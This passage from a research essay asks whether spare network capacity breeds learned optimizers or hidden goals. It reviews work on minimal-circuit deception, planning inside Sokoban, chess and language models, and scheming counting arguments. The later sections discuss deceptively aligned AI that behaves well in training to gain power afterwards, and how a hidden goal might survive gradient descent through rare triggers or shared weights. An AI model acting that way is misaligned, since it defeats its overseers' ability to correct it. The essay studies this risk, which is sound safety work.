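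This is the best version I know of the claim that a full network has no room for deception. But it requires a truly minimal circuit, and Christiano could not prove it even for that case. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon. The natural proof would be to take any daemon and cut out the unnecessary reasoning, but that reasoning might be so tangled up with the rest of the circuit that no efficient method could find it. Christiano also thought the answer would have little direct importance, since almost all realistic training methods strongly favour simplicity, but he hoped working on it would produce useful concepts.

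Hubinger took up the question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) and argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. He uses "deceptive" more broadly than Christiano's worry would suggest, for any policy that fails in a harmful way in some situation. His argument goes as follows:

1. Assume that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well first searches for a good policy and then runs it. The tasks might take the form "here are some labelled images; now classify this one".
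2. Assume that for at least one task in the set, this search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into a single large task, which begins by drawing one of them at random and then stays within it.
4. Performance on the large task is just average performance on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest one for both.
5. That circuit will sometimes draw the bad task, find the deceptive policy and run it. The smallest circuit for the large task is therefore deceptive.

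The argument works because a fast search for policies need not find fast policies. Pressure on the outer circuit removes waste from the search, but the search may select policies for some other property, such as being easy to find. Hubinger suggests that easily found policies would tend to be simple, and he considers simple optimizers likely to have the wrong goals.

Hubinger argues that a learning procedure can take fewer gates than a lookup table, because the table grows with every problem it has to cover, while the learning procedure stays the same size. If each problem adds 1,000 gates to the table and a learning procedure takes 5 million, the table is larger once it covers more than 5,000 problems. This is the compression argument with size measured in gates instead of bits.

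One commenter on the post noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or relies on the circuit performing search. It would work for any property that the smallest circuit for a set of tasks might have. Hubinger agreed, and said that the details about search were there to make the assumptions plausible. So the proof is valid but adds little, and its conclusion depends on whether the first two assumptions are true.

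Another commenter doubted the first. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they can't write down a good image classifier directly, but that a direct classifier would still be faster if someone could find it. By Christiano's reasoning, the smallest circuit should skip the search and contain its result. In reply, Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are so many such functions that it is hard to imagine anything much better than a procedure like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table of stored answers would not work best there, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to do better than a general search.

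I find the commenter's objection persuasive for narrow tasks and Hubinger's answer persuasive for very broad ones. Even for broad tasks, his answer depends on the second assumption, that the search will find a harmful policy for some task, and he gives only a general argument for it. He concludes only that a time penalty can't be the whole solution, though it might be part of one.

Deception can also survive a time penalty in simpler ways. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger points out that a network with memory could work out once that good behaviour serves its purposes and then look up the conclusion, which takes hardly any time. Paul Colognese raised another problem, which *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews. A limit on the maximum number of steps leaves spare time on easy inputs. If hard inputs take 100 steps and easy ones take 20, a program with a limit of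 100 has 80 spare steps on each easy input. Colognese therefore prefers a penalty on the average number of steps, which counts every unnecessary step against the program. A network with a fixed number of layers likewise has to be deep enough for its hardest inputs, which leaves spare layers on easier ones.

### Why a hurried search may have a cruder goal

Even if a time penalty makes learned optimizers less common, it may make the remaining ones worse. A learned optimizer has to judge its options by some criterion, and using the training objective itself can take a lot of computation. A proxy that usually correlates with the training objective may be much quicker to assess.

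Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to explain this. Natural selection favours people who pass on their genes, but people mostly care about things such as food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. In effect, evolution has already selected useful things to care about, so the brain can work on how to get them.

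Suppose a network has 100 steps for each decision. If it needs 80 of them to calculate how its options affect the training objective, it has 20 left to search for better options. If it uses a proxy that takes 10 steps to assess, it has 90 left. The proxy could easily lead to better results in training even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as its relationship to the training objective is stable there. Outside training that relationship may no longer hold, and the network will then use its 90 steps to pursue the proxy.

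For this reason Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword". They don't estimate how the two effects compare. An engineer who added such a penalty might get fewer learned optimizers, each more likely to have the wrong objective, so the penalty could increase or decrease safety overall.

### Many shallow circuits instead of one search

All of this assumes that training selects for short descriptions, or at least behaves as if it did. The 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes that assumption. A human programmer often looks for the shortest program that solves a problem, and may not care how long it runs. Gradient descent starts with a fixed amount of computation, roughly 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, and adjusts the parameters to make the best use of it. Leaving some of this computation unused has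 no benefit, and a search would take up computation that a better set of heuristics could use. The post therefore argues that gradient descent will produce a "diffuse bundle of heuristics" more often than a search.

Weight decay penalises large weights, not long descriptions, so it doesn't give the compression argument the support it needs. The two penalties sometimes favour the same solution, as in the grokking experiments, where the more general circuit also needed smaller weights. But that circuit added numbers rather than searching, so the experiments don't show that weight decay favours search.

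One reply to the post is that gradient descent may favour simple behaviour without any penalty. If more parameter settings produce simple behaviours than complicated ones, training that starts from a random setting is more likely to end up with a simple one. The post's author thought that this argument needed further assumptions about how parameters relate to behaviour. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers whether training arrives at the simplest solution regardless of the route, or at a solution that depends on which pieces the network learns first. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the first possibility but took both seriously. The compression argument works best if the first is right. If the second is right, a search that would be shorter than everything else might still never form, because no series of useful steps leads to it.

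Some of the disagreement is about what counts as search. The post counts a process as search only if it evaluates several candidates before choosing one. One critic used the word for any general method that takes an objective and returns a plan that does well on it. The critic pointed out that people solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into parts and using analogies, without trying many solutions. A network could therefore plan well by the critic's definition while barely searching by the post's. The post's author also allows that search might still win on tasks with few shortcuts, such as mazes that change every time. Experiments with trained planners can test this better than further argument can.

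On this view, gradient descent builds an enormous number of shallow circuits in a language model, each suited to a particular kind of input. Every update adjusts the weights to do better on particular examples, so it favors circuits that help with those examples right away, even if a general search procedure would be more useful across all the problems the model will face. Csordás and colleagues found that language models show little sign of using their layers for long chains of reasoning, which fits this view but doesn't confirm it, since a model could still carry out a short search across a few layers.

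If the view is right, spare capacity would mostly go to more heuristics. That seems safer than a stronger search, but shallow circuits can be combined. Simple logic gates can together implement any computer program, and a language model that writes out its reasoning can use the result of one pass in the next. A model made entirely of shallow parts could therefore carry out a long search that none of its parts could perform alone.

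A network could also have a goal without searching. A thermostat compares the current temperature with the desired one and switches the heating on or off. It does not search through alternatives, but its setting represents an outcome and controls what it does. The 2022 post acknowledges that gradient descent might well select for this kind of control, including internal representations of outcomes. A network could implement it with a few parameters and a step or two of computation, so a size limit tight enough to rule out search could still leave room for a goal.

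## Networks that learned to plan, and how size mattered

The best-understood network that learned to plan is also one of the smallest. It plays a puzzle game and has 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Some language models hundreds of times the puzzle-playing network's size fail to plan even one word ahead. Researchers have examined the insides of both kinds of network, so we can compare how size affected each.

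### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained networks to play the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. Their networks were "model-free", with no built-in simulator for trying out moves and no built-in search procedure. Even so, they rivalled programs that had both, and they solved more levels when they had extra time before the first move.

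Guez and colleagues' design, called DRC, has a grid of memory cells that matches the game board, so each square has its own set of activations. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, so it computes nine layers in sequence. It also carries its memory over from one move to the next.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of this kind on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. The researchers then made the trained agent stand still at the start of each level while its network kept running. With six of these "thinking steps" it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The extra time helped most where the solution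 was long, or where an early push would earn a quick point but spoil the rest of the level.

The agent also seems to have gained computing time by walking in circles. In some levels, mostly at the start, it walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

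As training continued, thinking steps became more useful on hard levels but less useful on medium ones, perhaps because the agent was learning better heuristics for the medium levels. If so, one network can use both search and heuristics, relying on each where it works best.

To look for the plan itself, the researchers trained a probe, the small separate model used in the decoding test, to predict the direction in which a box would later leave each square. It scored 86.4% on a measure that penalizes both false predictions and missed moves. They then edited the activations so that the probe would predict a different direction, and the agent pushed the box that way in 43.7% of cases on average. In 77.8% of cases, the edit worked for at least one of the three other directions.

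Edits tended to fail when they would have sent a box to a place from which it could never reach a target. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually switched to a better route. An agent that blindly followed stored arrows would have pushed the box to the bad spot anyway and would not have switched routes. Taufeeque and colleagues considered it settled that the agent uses a plan. They were less sure that it searches, because they could not find several plans in the activations at the same time or anything that compared them.

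### Changing the route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar agent. They would call it a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To test whether it acted on its plans, they built two sets of 200 levels, each level with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers edited its activations to send it the long way, and counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level.

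Edits to the agent's path succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar strength succeeded much less often, in about 28% to 34% of attempts for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for the box's. Bush and colleagues also saw plans form in levels with more boxes than the agent had seen in training, and in levels where a wall appeared partway through and blocked the obvious route.

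The agent therefore passes the tests of decoding and alteration. It also largely passes the other two, since it carried out the altered plans competently and coped with unfamiliar levels. But the edits changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. A full retargeting test would make the agent treat an ordinary floor square as a target and push a box there around any obstacles.

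### How the agent builds a plan

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network arrives at it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the activations mark a route. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

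The network builds a route as follows:

1. It activates path channels on squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these short paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It extends them more strongly in a straight line than around a corner.
3. Where a path runs into a wall or another obstacle, the activation turns negative. The negative value spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative.
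4. Where two paths would take a box off the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

Working from both ends saves time. If the path grew by one square per round from each end, a box and a target ten squares apart would be connected after five rounds instead of ten.

Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%. So the network doesn't use its spare capacity to plan.

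The procedure also works on boards much larger than those used in training. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when the researchers strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. A stored list of routes could not have produced this result. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks that they had trained separately, so it was not peculiar to the first.

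Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a learned optimizer whose internal objective differs slightly from its training objective. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step, but the path activations do not record how long a path is. The agent usually prefers short paths only because they connect to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. In their slides for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

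Whether the Sokoban agent meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly one reads "search" and "objective". The agent holds competing paths and chooses between them, which the earlier probes had left in doubt. However, it chooses square by square and does not appear to score whole plans. Its objective is spread across the weights that start paths at targets, erase blocked paths and select the strongest. These weights are enough to steer behaviour towards an outcome, but it would be hard to locate the goal in one place in the network.

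### Nine steps, arranged differently

Bush and colleagues also examined two DRC agents with other shapes. All three versions run nine layers of computation before each move, but they differ in how many of those layers have their own weights:

| Layers with their own weights | Passes through them per move | Training steps | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 million | 84.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 100 million | 94.2% |
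| 3 | 3 | 250 million | 97.3% |

The single-layer agent is the closest thing in this work to a network under a tight limit on parameters. Probes could still read a plan from it, the plan improved with extra time, and edits to the plan changed what the agent did. But five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more medium-difficulty levels, compared with 5.3% for the nine-layer agent. Cutting the number of separate layers thus made planning less effective without removing it. The three-layer agent had two and a half times as much training as the others, so the table can't show which shape is best.

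Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of planning in a network without memory, which has 24 blocks and starts afresh at each move. Its plan for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its plan for its own movements up to about the sixteenth. However, the network without memory that the 2024 study used for comparison played much worse than the DRC agent, so recurrence seems to help considerably.

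All of these networks process the board as a grid, which suits a game where each square affects only its neighbours. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, another game on a grid, a DRC agent's plans seemed to reach only as far as a nearby pill or ghost. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the network alone. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban agent. It processes each position once and outputs a probability for every legal move. Playing this way, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess,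 an online chess site.

A network can find a strong move by recognising a familiar pattern, without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the correct line of play in them. About 22,500 puzzles remained. Many began with a sacrifice, whose purpose becomes clear only later.

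The researchers then made a small change to each position that altered the best move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran the full network on both versions and copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. If the network was looking ahead to its own next move after the opponent's reply, copying the activations for the square where that move would end should have a large effect on its choice of first move. Doing so in one of the later layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the activations for the most important unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

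Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, switching off this one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, could lower the probability the network gave the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. A probe read the network's own move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

Leela does well on two of the four tests, decoding and alteration. The edits damaged the network's choice instead of replacing one intended line of play with another, so they did not test retargeting. The results were also weaker on puzzles where the first two moves ended on different squares. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they selected puzzles in which it was especially likely to do so.

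Later work has found both more look-ahead and clearer limits to it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how much it does so varies strongly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead experiments on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the mechanism had failed there or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's expectations about good moves, can override the look-ahead, which means a network can contain a planning mechanism that doesn't determine what it does.

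The researchers used the smaller network only to filter the puzzles, so the choice of puzzles doesn't show that only the larger network plans. The smaller network might also look ahead, but less far or less reliably, and still fail the same puzzles.

### Planning a word ahead

Games reward planning directly. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, so it is less obvious why they would learn to prepare for later ones. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine distinguished two explanations for why a model's activations might contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help the current prediction. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes what it needs for the current prediction, and this happens to be useful later too.

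They tested this with myopic training, in which the computation at each token can't adapt to serve later tokens. If ordinary training produces a better model, the difference measures pre-caching. Transformers learned to pre-cache on an artificial task that required it. Models the size of GPT-2 showed much less sign of it on ordinary text, which supported the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching was more important in larger models, an early indication that scale matters, though preparing useful information is very different from pursuing an outcome.

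Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a higher standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Being able to decode the later word isn't enough, because a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need a plan for its later numbers to be predictable.

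Their simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to select "accountant" before it can determine that the next word should be "an". They ran this test on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always produced "a", the more common word. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

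The smaller models failed to plan ahead even when they could work out the answer. In another task, five dogs are present and four leave. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog" because they didn't use the answer to choose the verb one word earlier.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into features that are easier to interpret. They found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the model produced the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed greatly improved its choices, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These mid-sized models seem to have had the parts of a planning mechanism but activated too few of them when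 they failed.

These results pass the decoding and alteration tests, but the evidence from retargeting is weaker. When the researchers steered a model towards a planned word, it often produced that word but seldom put the article in front of it. Changing the stored outcome did not reliably change the steps towards it, which it should do if the model is planning flexibly.

The models planned even less in rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines and asked for a second line to each. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers edited the activations at the end of the first line to introduce a different rhyme, the larger models switched to it in about 40% of cases. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original line's words did, so the models had picked a sound early without choosing the earlier words to lead to it.

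Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", that model activated a feature for "rabbit" and built the second line to lead up to the word. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so this case doesn't show how large a model has to be to plan this way. In the Qwen-3 models, features for a specific upcoming word sometimes shaped a short phrase such as "in the night", and did so more often in the larger models. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

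Other studies also give reason to doubt that planning simply appears at a certain size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for where open language models store planning information. Its results link the formation of such a location to particular combinations of scale and architecture, and show that a model can represent a future word well without one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that plans reached only a few tokens ahead on one artificial task, but much further on a path-finding task that required longer plans.

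Hanna and Ameisen think that planning is hard for a model to implement, and that models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce the loss. On their account, a model may learn to choose "an" but not to plan couplets because choosing "an" reduces its loss more and it is too small to learn both. Ordinary training also reduces the pressure to plan, because when the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an", and the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning exposes a model to the consequences of its earlier choices, as it did with the Sokoban agent, so it might produce more planning.

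### Subgoals in networks that imitate

A network can learn about goals by predicting the actions of something that has them. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order. Some agents moved on a simple grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards and no indication of which colour an agent was heading for.

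To predict well, a network had to work out the destination from the movements. In the grid world, probes could read the current destination from the activations, and they became more accurate as the agent completed more of its route. The networks had learned what Kobayashi and colleagues call temporally abstract actions, which cover many steps at once, such as "go to the blue square" instead of "move left".

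The researchers then trained a small controller for each colour. Each controller linearly adjusts the activations between two layers and leaves the original network unchanged. When the researchers switched the controllers on in a chosen order, the network steered the agent to one colour after another. It had a high success rate on colour sequences that were in new orders and longer than any in its training. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, which makes sense if the later layers turn a destination into individual movements.

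Of all the cases here, this comes closest to passing the four tests. Researchers can read, alter and replace the destination, and the network then pursues the new one in unfamiliar tasks. However, they trained these controllers with the correct destinations as labels, so some of the steering ability may come from the controllers. The paper partly addresses this with another network that learned to generate suitable controllers without labels.

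The goals the original network learned to represent were the destinations of the agents it imitated. By itself, it had no preference for blue over red, and it could act as if it had either goal, depending on the evidence it received or on the controller.

### When a larger network still cannot search

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, like a map of towns and roads. Deciding whether one point can be reached from another is a basic search problem. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained transformers on this problem and found that they learned to search when given suitable training data. Each point's activations stored the set of points reachable from it, and the layers merged these sets, so the distance searched could grow exponentially from layer to layer.

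But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and making the transformers larger did not help. Letting them write out intermediate steps did not remove the difficulty either. The task rewarded search directly, so the larger transformers' failure to learn it is the clearest evidence against the idea that search appears by itself once a network has room for it.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer part of an explanation in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the problem for graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L. The diameter is the number of links on the shortest route between the two connected points that are furthest apart. Two layers can handle a diameter of up to 9, three layers up to 27 and four layers up to 81.

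Whether training finds this solution depends on how many of the training graphs exceed the limit. Graphs within the limit push the network towards the general procedure, but if most exceed it, the network instead learns a shortcut based on how many links each point has. When Ye and colleagues restricted the training data to graphs within the limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact procedure.

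This result supports one part of the case for constrained networks, since a network with too little serial depth for its training data learned a heuristic instead of a search. But it also solved the problem less reliably, so the constraint removed a useful ability. The same network could learn to search if it trained on easier examples, so limiting depth doesn't rule out search by itself. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work in which the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. A few extra layers should therefore be enough for much larger graphs, and the failures that Saparov and colleagues observed probably have more to do with learning the search procedure than with having enough layers to run it.

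### What size changed, and how long the goals lasted

The smallest Qwen-3 model has more than 400 times as many parameters as the Sokoban agent, yet it can't plan for the word "accountant". What else each network has to learn helps explain the difference. The Sokoban agent has only one game to learn, and a bad early push can lose it most of its reward. Choosing "an" over "a" is a tiny part of a language model's loss, and it competes for capacity with everything else in the training text.

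So a small network can learn to plan if its task rewards planning enough, and a larger one may plan where a smaller one does not, because it has the capacity to learn things that reduce the loss less. If that is right, shrinking a language model would remove some of its planning, starting with the planning that contributed least to its performance, along with other abilities of similar value. The comparisons can't show whether depth or width made the difference, since larger language models usually have more layers as well as wider ones.

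The goals in these experiments were also short-lived. A task goal is an outcome that the current task sets, and it lapses when the task ends. "Accountant" matters for two or three tokens, and a coloured location matters only until the agent gets there. The Sokoban agent favours having boxes on targets in every level, but it has only ever had one task, and the board shows where the targets are.

Deceptive alignment would require a network to keep the same goal across tasks. The network would have to behave well in one situation to bring about an outcome in another, even when nothing in its input specified that outcome. A network could use a planning mechanism to pursue such a goal, but the mechanism doesn't create the goal. To find such a goal, a researcher would have to give the same network several unrelated tasks and check whether one internal variable steered its choices in all of them.

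## Whether an unneeded goal can form and persist in unused capacity

The goals of the planning networks all helped with the tasks those networks learned. The worry about spare capacity is that a network might acquire a goal its task doesn't require, in the part of the network the task doesn't use. Such a goal would have to form and then survive the rest of training. These steps need separate explanations, because a training process that would never create a goal might still fail to remove one.

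An unneeded goal also can't be idle, since a circuit that never affects an output isn't a goal. If the circuit makes outputs worse during training, gradient descent will push against it. The goal would therefore have to affect outputs only in situations that are rare or absent in training, or lead to the same outputs that training rewards. A deceptively aligned network produces the rewarded outputs until its situation changes.

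### Counting the goals that do well in training

*Counting arguments in ai safety* describes a counting argument as one that starts from a space with many more Xs than Ys and concludes that, without a strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines such an argument about AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. He calls these systems schemers, and other writers call similar systems deceptively aligned.

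Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. If it does well without scheming, it must have a fairly specific goal, such as getting coins, getting something that almost always comes with coins, or getting the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over the whole of the future. Whatever it wants, it has the same reason to collect coins now, provided good behaviour in training helps it gain power later. Far more goals are therefore compatible with scheming than with doing well without scheming, so on this argument training will probably produce a schemer.

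Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. People can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, because they don't arrange the parts at random. Training doesn't select goals at random either. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 steps of gradient descent would cancel that advantage if each step could halve the set of candidates, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. The number of candidates of each type also doesn't show which type training selects for.

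Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that many different goals would lead to scheming and that nobody has a strong account of why training would avoid all of them, so scheming should be taken seriously. He admits the argument is informal. His overall estimate of about a 25% chance of scheming applies to systems that already pursue goals coherently and understand that they are in training. The argument therefore concerns which goal such a system would have, and it gives no reason to expect goals to form wherever a network has spare capacity.

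Belrose and Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), partly because the same reasoning would imply that neural networks fail on new data. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than generalise, yet trained networks often generalise well. A forum commenter pointed out that engineers worked for years on methods to prevent this failure, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it also implies that the outcome depends more on the training method than on how many functions of each kind exist.

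### What an extra goal costs

In a forum discussion of Carlsmith's report, Quintin Pope argued that the counting argument also counts the wrong things. One could use the same reasoning to show that an image generator will secretly draw a llama in its early layers, delete it, and then draw what the user asked for, because there are many possible llamas to draw and only one way to draw none.

The argument should be based on the number of possible networks, not the number of possible llamas. A network that draws a hidden llama needs particular values for the parameters that draw it. In a network that doesn't, those parameters can take almost any values as long as later layers ignore the result, so vastly more networks lack a hidden llama than have one. Pope thinks the same reasoning applies to a hidden goal. The network would need circuits to represent the goal and to work out that doing well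 in training serves it, and each additional computation further restricts the parameter values.

An invented example shows how the two effects compare. If any of a million goals would do, the number of suitable networks is a million times larger than if only one would. A million is about 2²⁰, so this variety is worth 20 bits. Now suppose the goal circuit needs 100 parameters, each correct to 4 bits, which means that it has to fall within one particular sixteenth of its range. Only one setting in

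16¹⁰⁰ = 2⁴⁰⁰

meets this requirement, so the circuit costs 400 bits. For every network with one of the million goals, there are about 2³⁸⁰ that do the same job without one. The circuit must save about 380 bits elsewhere to make up for this. Adding more goals hardly helps, since even a trillion of them would be worth only 40 bits.

Hubinger answered that a goal might well save that much. In his view, Pope wrongly treats the goal as an addition to a network that already knows how to do well in training. The network could get that knowledge by storing a detailed specification of what training rewards, or by having some long-term goal and using what it knows about the world to work out that it should do well in training. If the goal replaced 200 parameters of stored detail at 4 bits each, it would save 800 bits, twice as many as the goal itself takes up. This is the same tradeoff as in the maze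 example, where a search procedure could be shorter than a stored path.

Carlsmith gives a reason to think the saving would be small. A capable network's knowledge of the world already includes a representation of what its trainers reward, so it only needs something that marks this concept as its goal. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, it can mark one with 50 bits, so switching to a goal that was easier to mark would save at most 50 bits, not 380. On the other hand, a network that already had the machinery to pursue goals wouldn't need a whole new circuit for a new goal. It would only need capacity for the extra reasoning that connects the new goal with good behaviour in training.

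Neither Pope's argument nor Hubinger's supports the idea that goals develop in unused capacity. If Pope is right, an unneeded goal takes up parameters without any benefit. If Hubinger is right, the goal does part of the network's work in a way that saves capacity, which would matter most in a network with little to spare.

### Whether more room makes an accident more likely

A goal circuit might still arise by chance among parameters that the task leaves free. Adding idle parameters doesn't by itself change the odds. If a network gains 1,000 parameters that affect nothing, each with 16 possible values, the numbers of possible networks with and without the goal both grow by a factor of 16¹⁰⁰⁰, so the ratio between them is still 2³⁸⁰ to 1.

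A larger network does, however, offer more places for the circuit. Suppose the 100 parameters belong to ten neurons, and that any idle neuron could take any of the ten roles. The number of possible arrangements then grows quickly with the number of idle neurons:

| Idle neurons | Bits gained from the choice of places | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 358 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
| 1,000,000 | 199 | 181 |

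A larger network is therefore much more likely to contain an accidental goal, but with a million idle neurons the odds against it are still about 2¹⁸¹ to 1. These odds depend heavily on how complicated the circuit is. Specifying a single neuron with ten parameters would take 40 bits, and having a million possible places for it would offset 20 of them. A large network might contain something as simple as a thermostat by chance, but almost certainly not a circuit that had to reason about its own training.

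Pope also argued that there are more ways to build short circuits side by side than to build one long chain. In a transformer with 12 layers, six sequential steps can be assigned to layers in 924 ways, and two separate chains of three steps in 220 × 220 = 48,400 ways, about 52 times as many. This preference for short chains is less than six bits, but it grows with the length of the chain. It counts against deceptive reasoning in particular, because such reasoning has to get from a goal to its consequences and then to an output.

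All these calculations treat training as a random draw from the networks that perform well, but gradient descent follows a path from its starting point. Weight decay makes an accidental circuit even less likely to last. The counts can show that an argument from large numbers is incomplete, but not how likely a real network is to have a hidden goal.

### The exchange about spare neurons

Two people debated persistence more directly in the comments on the forum post *no really it predicts next tokens*, which argues that language models only predict text. One of them doubted that a hidden goal could last, because gradient descent adjusts every weight, and questioned whether it would leave part of a large network blank just because the network has many spare neurons.

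The other participant said yes, if the lottery ticket hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, some parts of a network happen to start out close to something useful, and training develops them. The participant said that training mainly stops the other parts from interfering. That could leave regions that the training objective constrains only weakly.

This participant also argued that training may never remove a behaviour that rarely affects the output. Suppose the behaviour appears in one of every million training examples, and each step of gradient descent averages over 1,000 examples. Then only about one step in 1,000 includes such an example, which contributes a thousandth of that step's average. In a run of 100,000 steps, gradient descent would push against the behaviour about 100 times, each time weakly. If the behaviour appears only in situations that never occur in training,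 gradient descent won't push against it at all.

Rarity alone wouldn't protect a circuit from weight decay, though. As the participant also argued, the circuit would be safer if it shared its weights with something useful. If the same neurons produce both a useful behaviour and an unneeded one, any small change that weakens the unneeded behaviour may also weaken the useful one. Suppose a group of weights lowers the loss by 0.1 through its useful behaviour and raises it by 0.001 through an unwanted one. Removing the whole group would raise the loss by 0.099. Gradient descent can remove the unwanted behaviour only if a series of small changes, each lowering the loss, separates it from the useful one.

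The most extreme example in the exchange was homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. If a network ran a useful algorithm this way, almost any small change to its weights would make the output nonsense, so gradient descent couldn't edit a goal inside the algorithm. The participant thought such a structure was unlikely to form and used it only to show that there can be computations that small adjustments cannot change.

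The sceptic replied that the network could memorise the cases in which the encrypted algorithm failed, but accepted that the algorithm and the memorised cases together might be stable. The sceptic then conceded that an underlying goal might persist once formed, but did not accept that one would form, arguing that most computations can happen in many more ways without a goal about the real world than with one.

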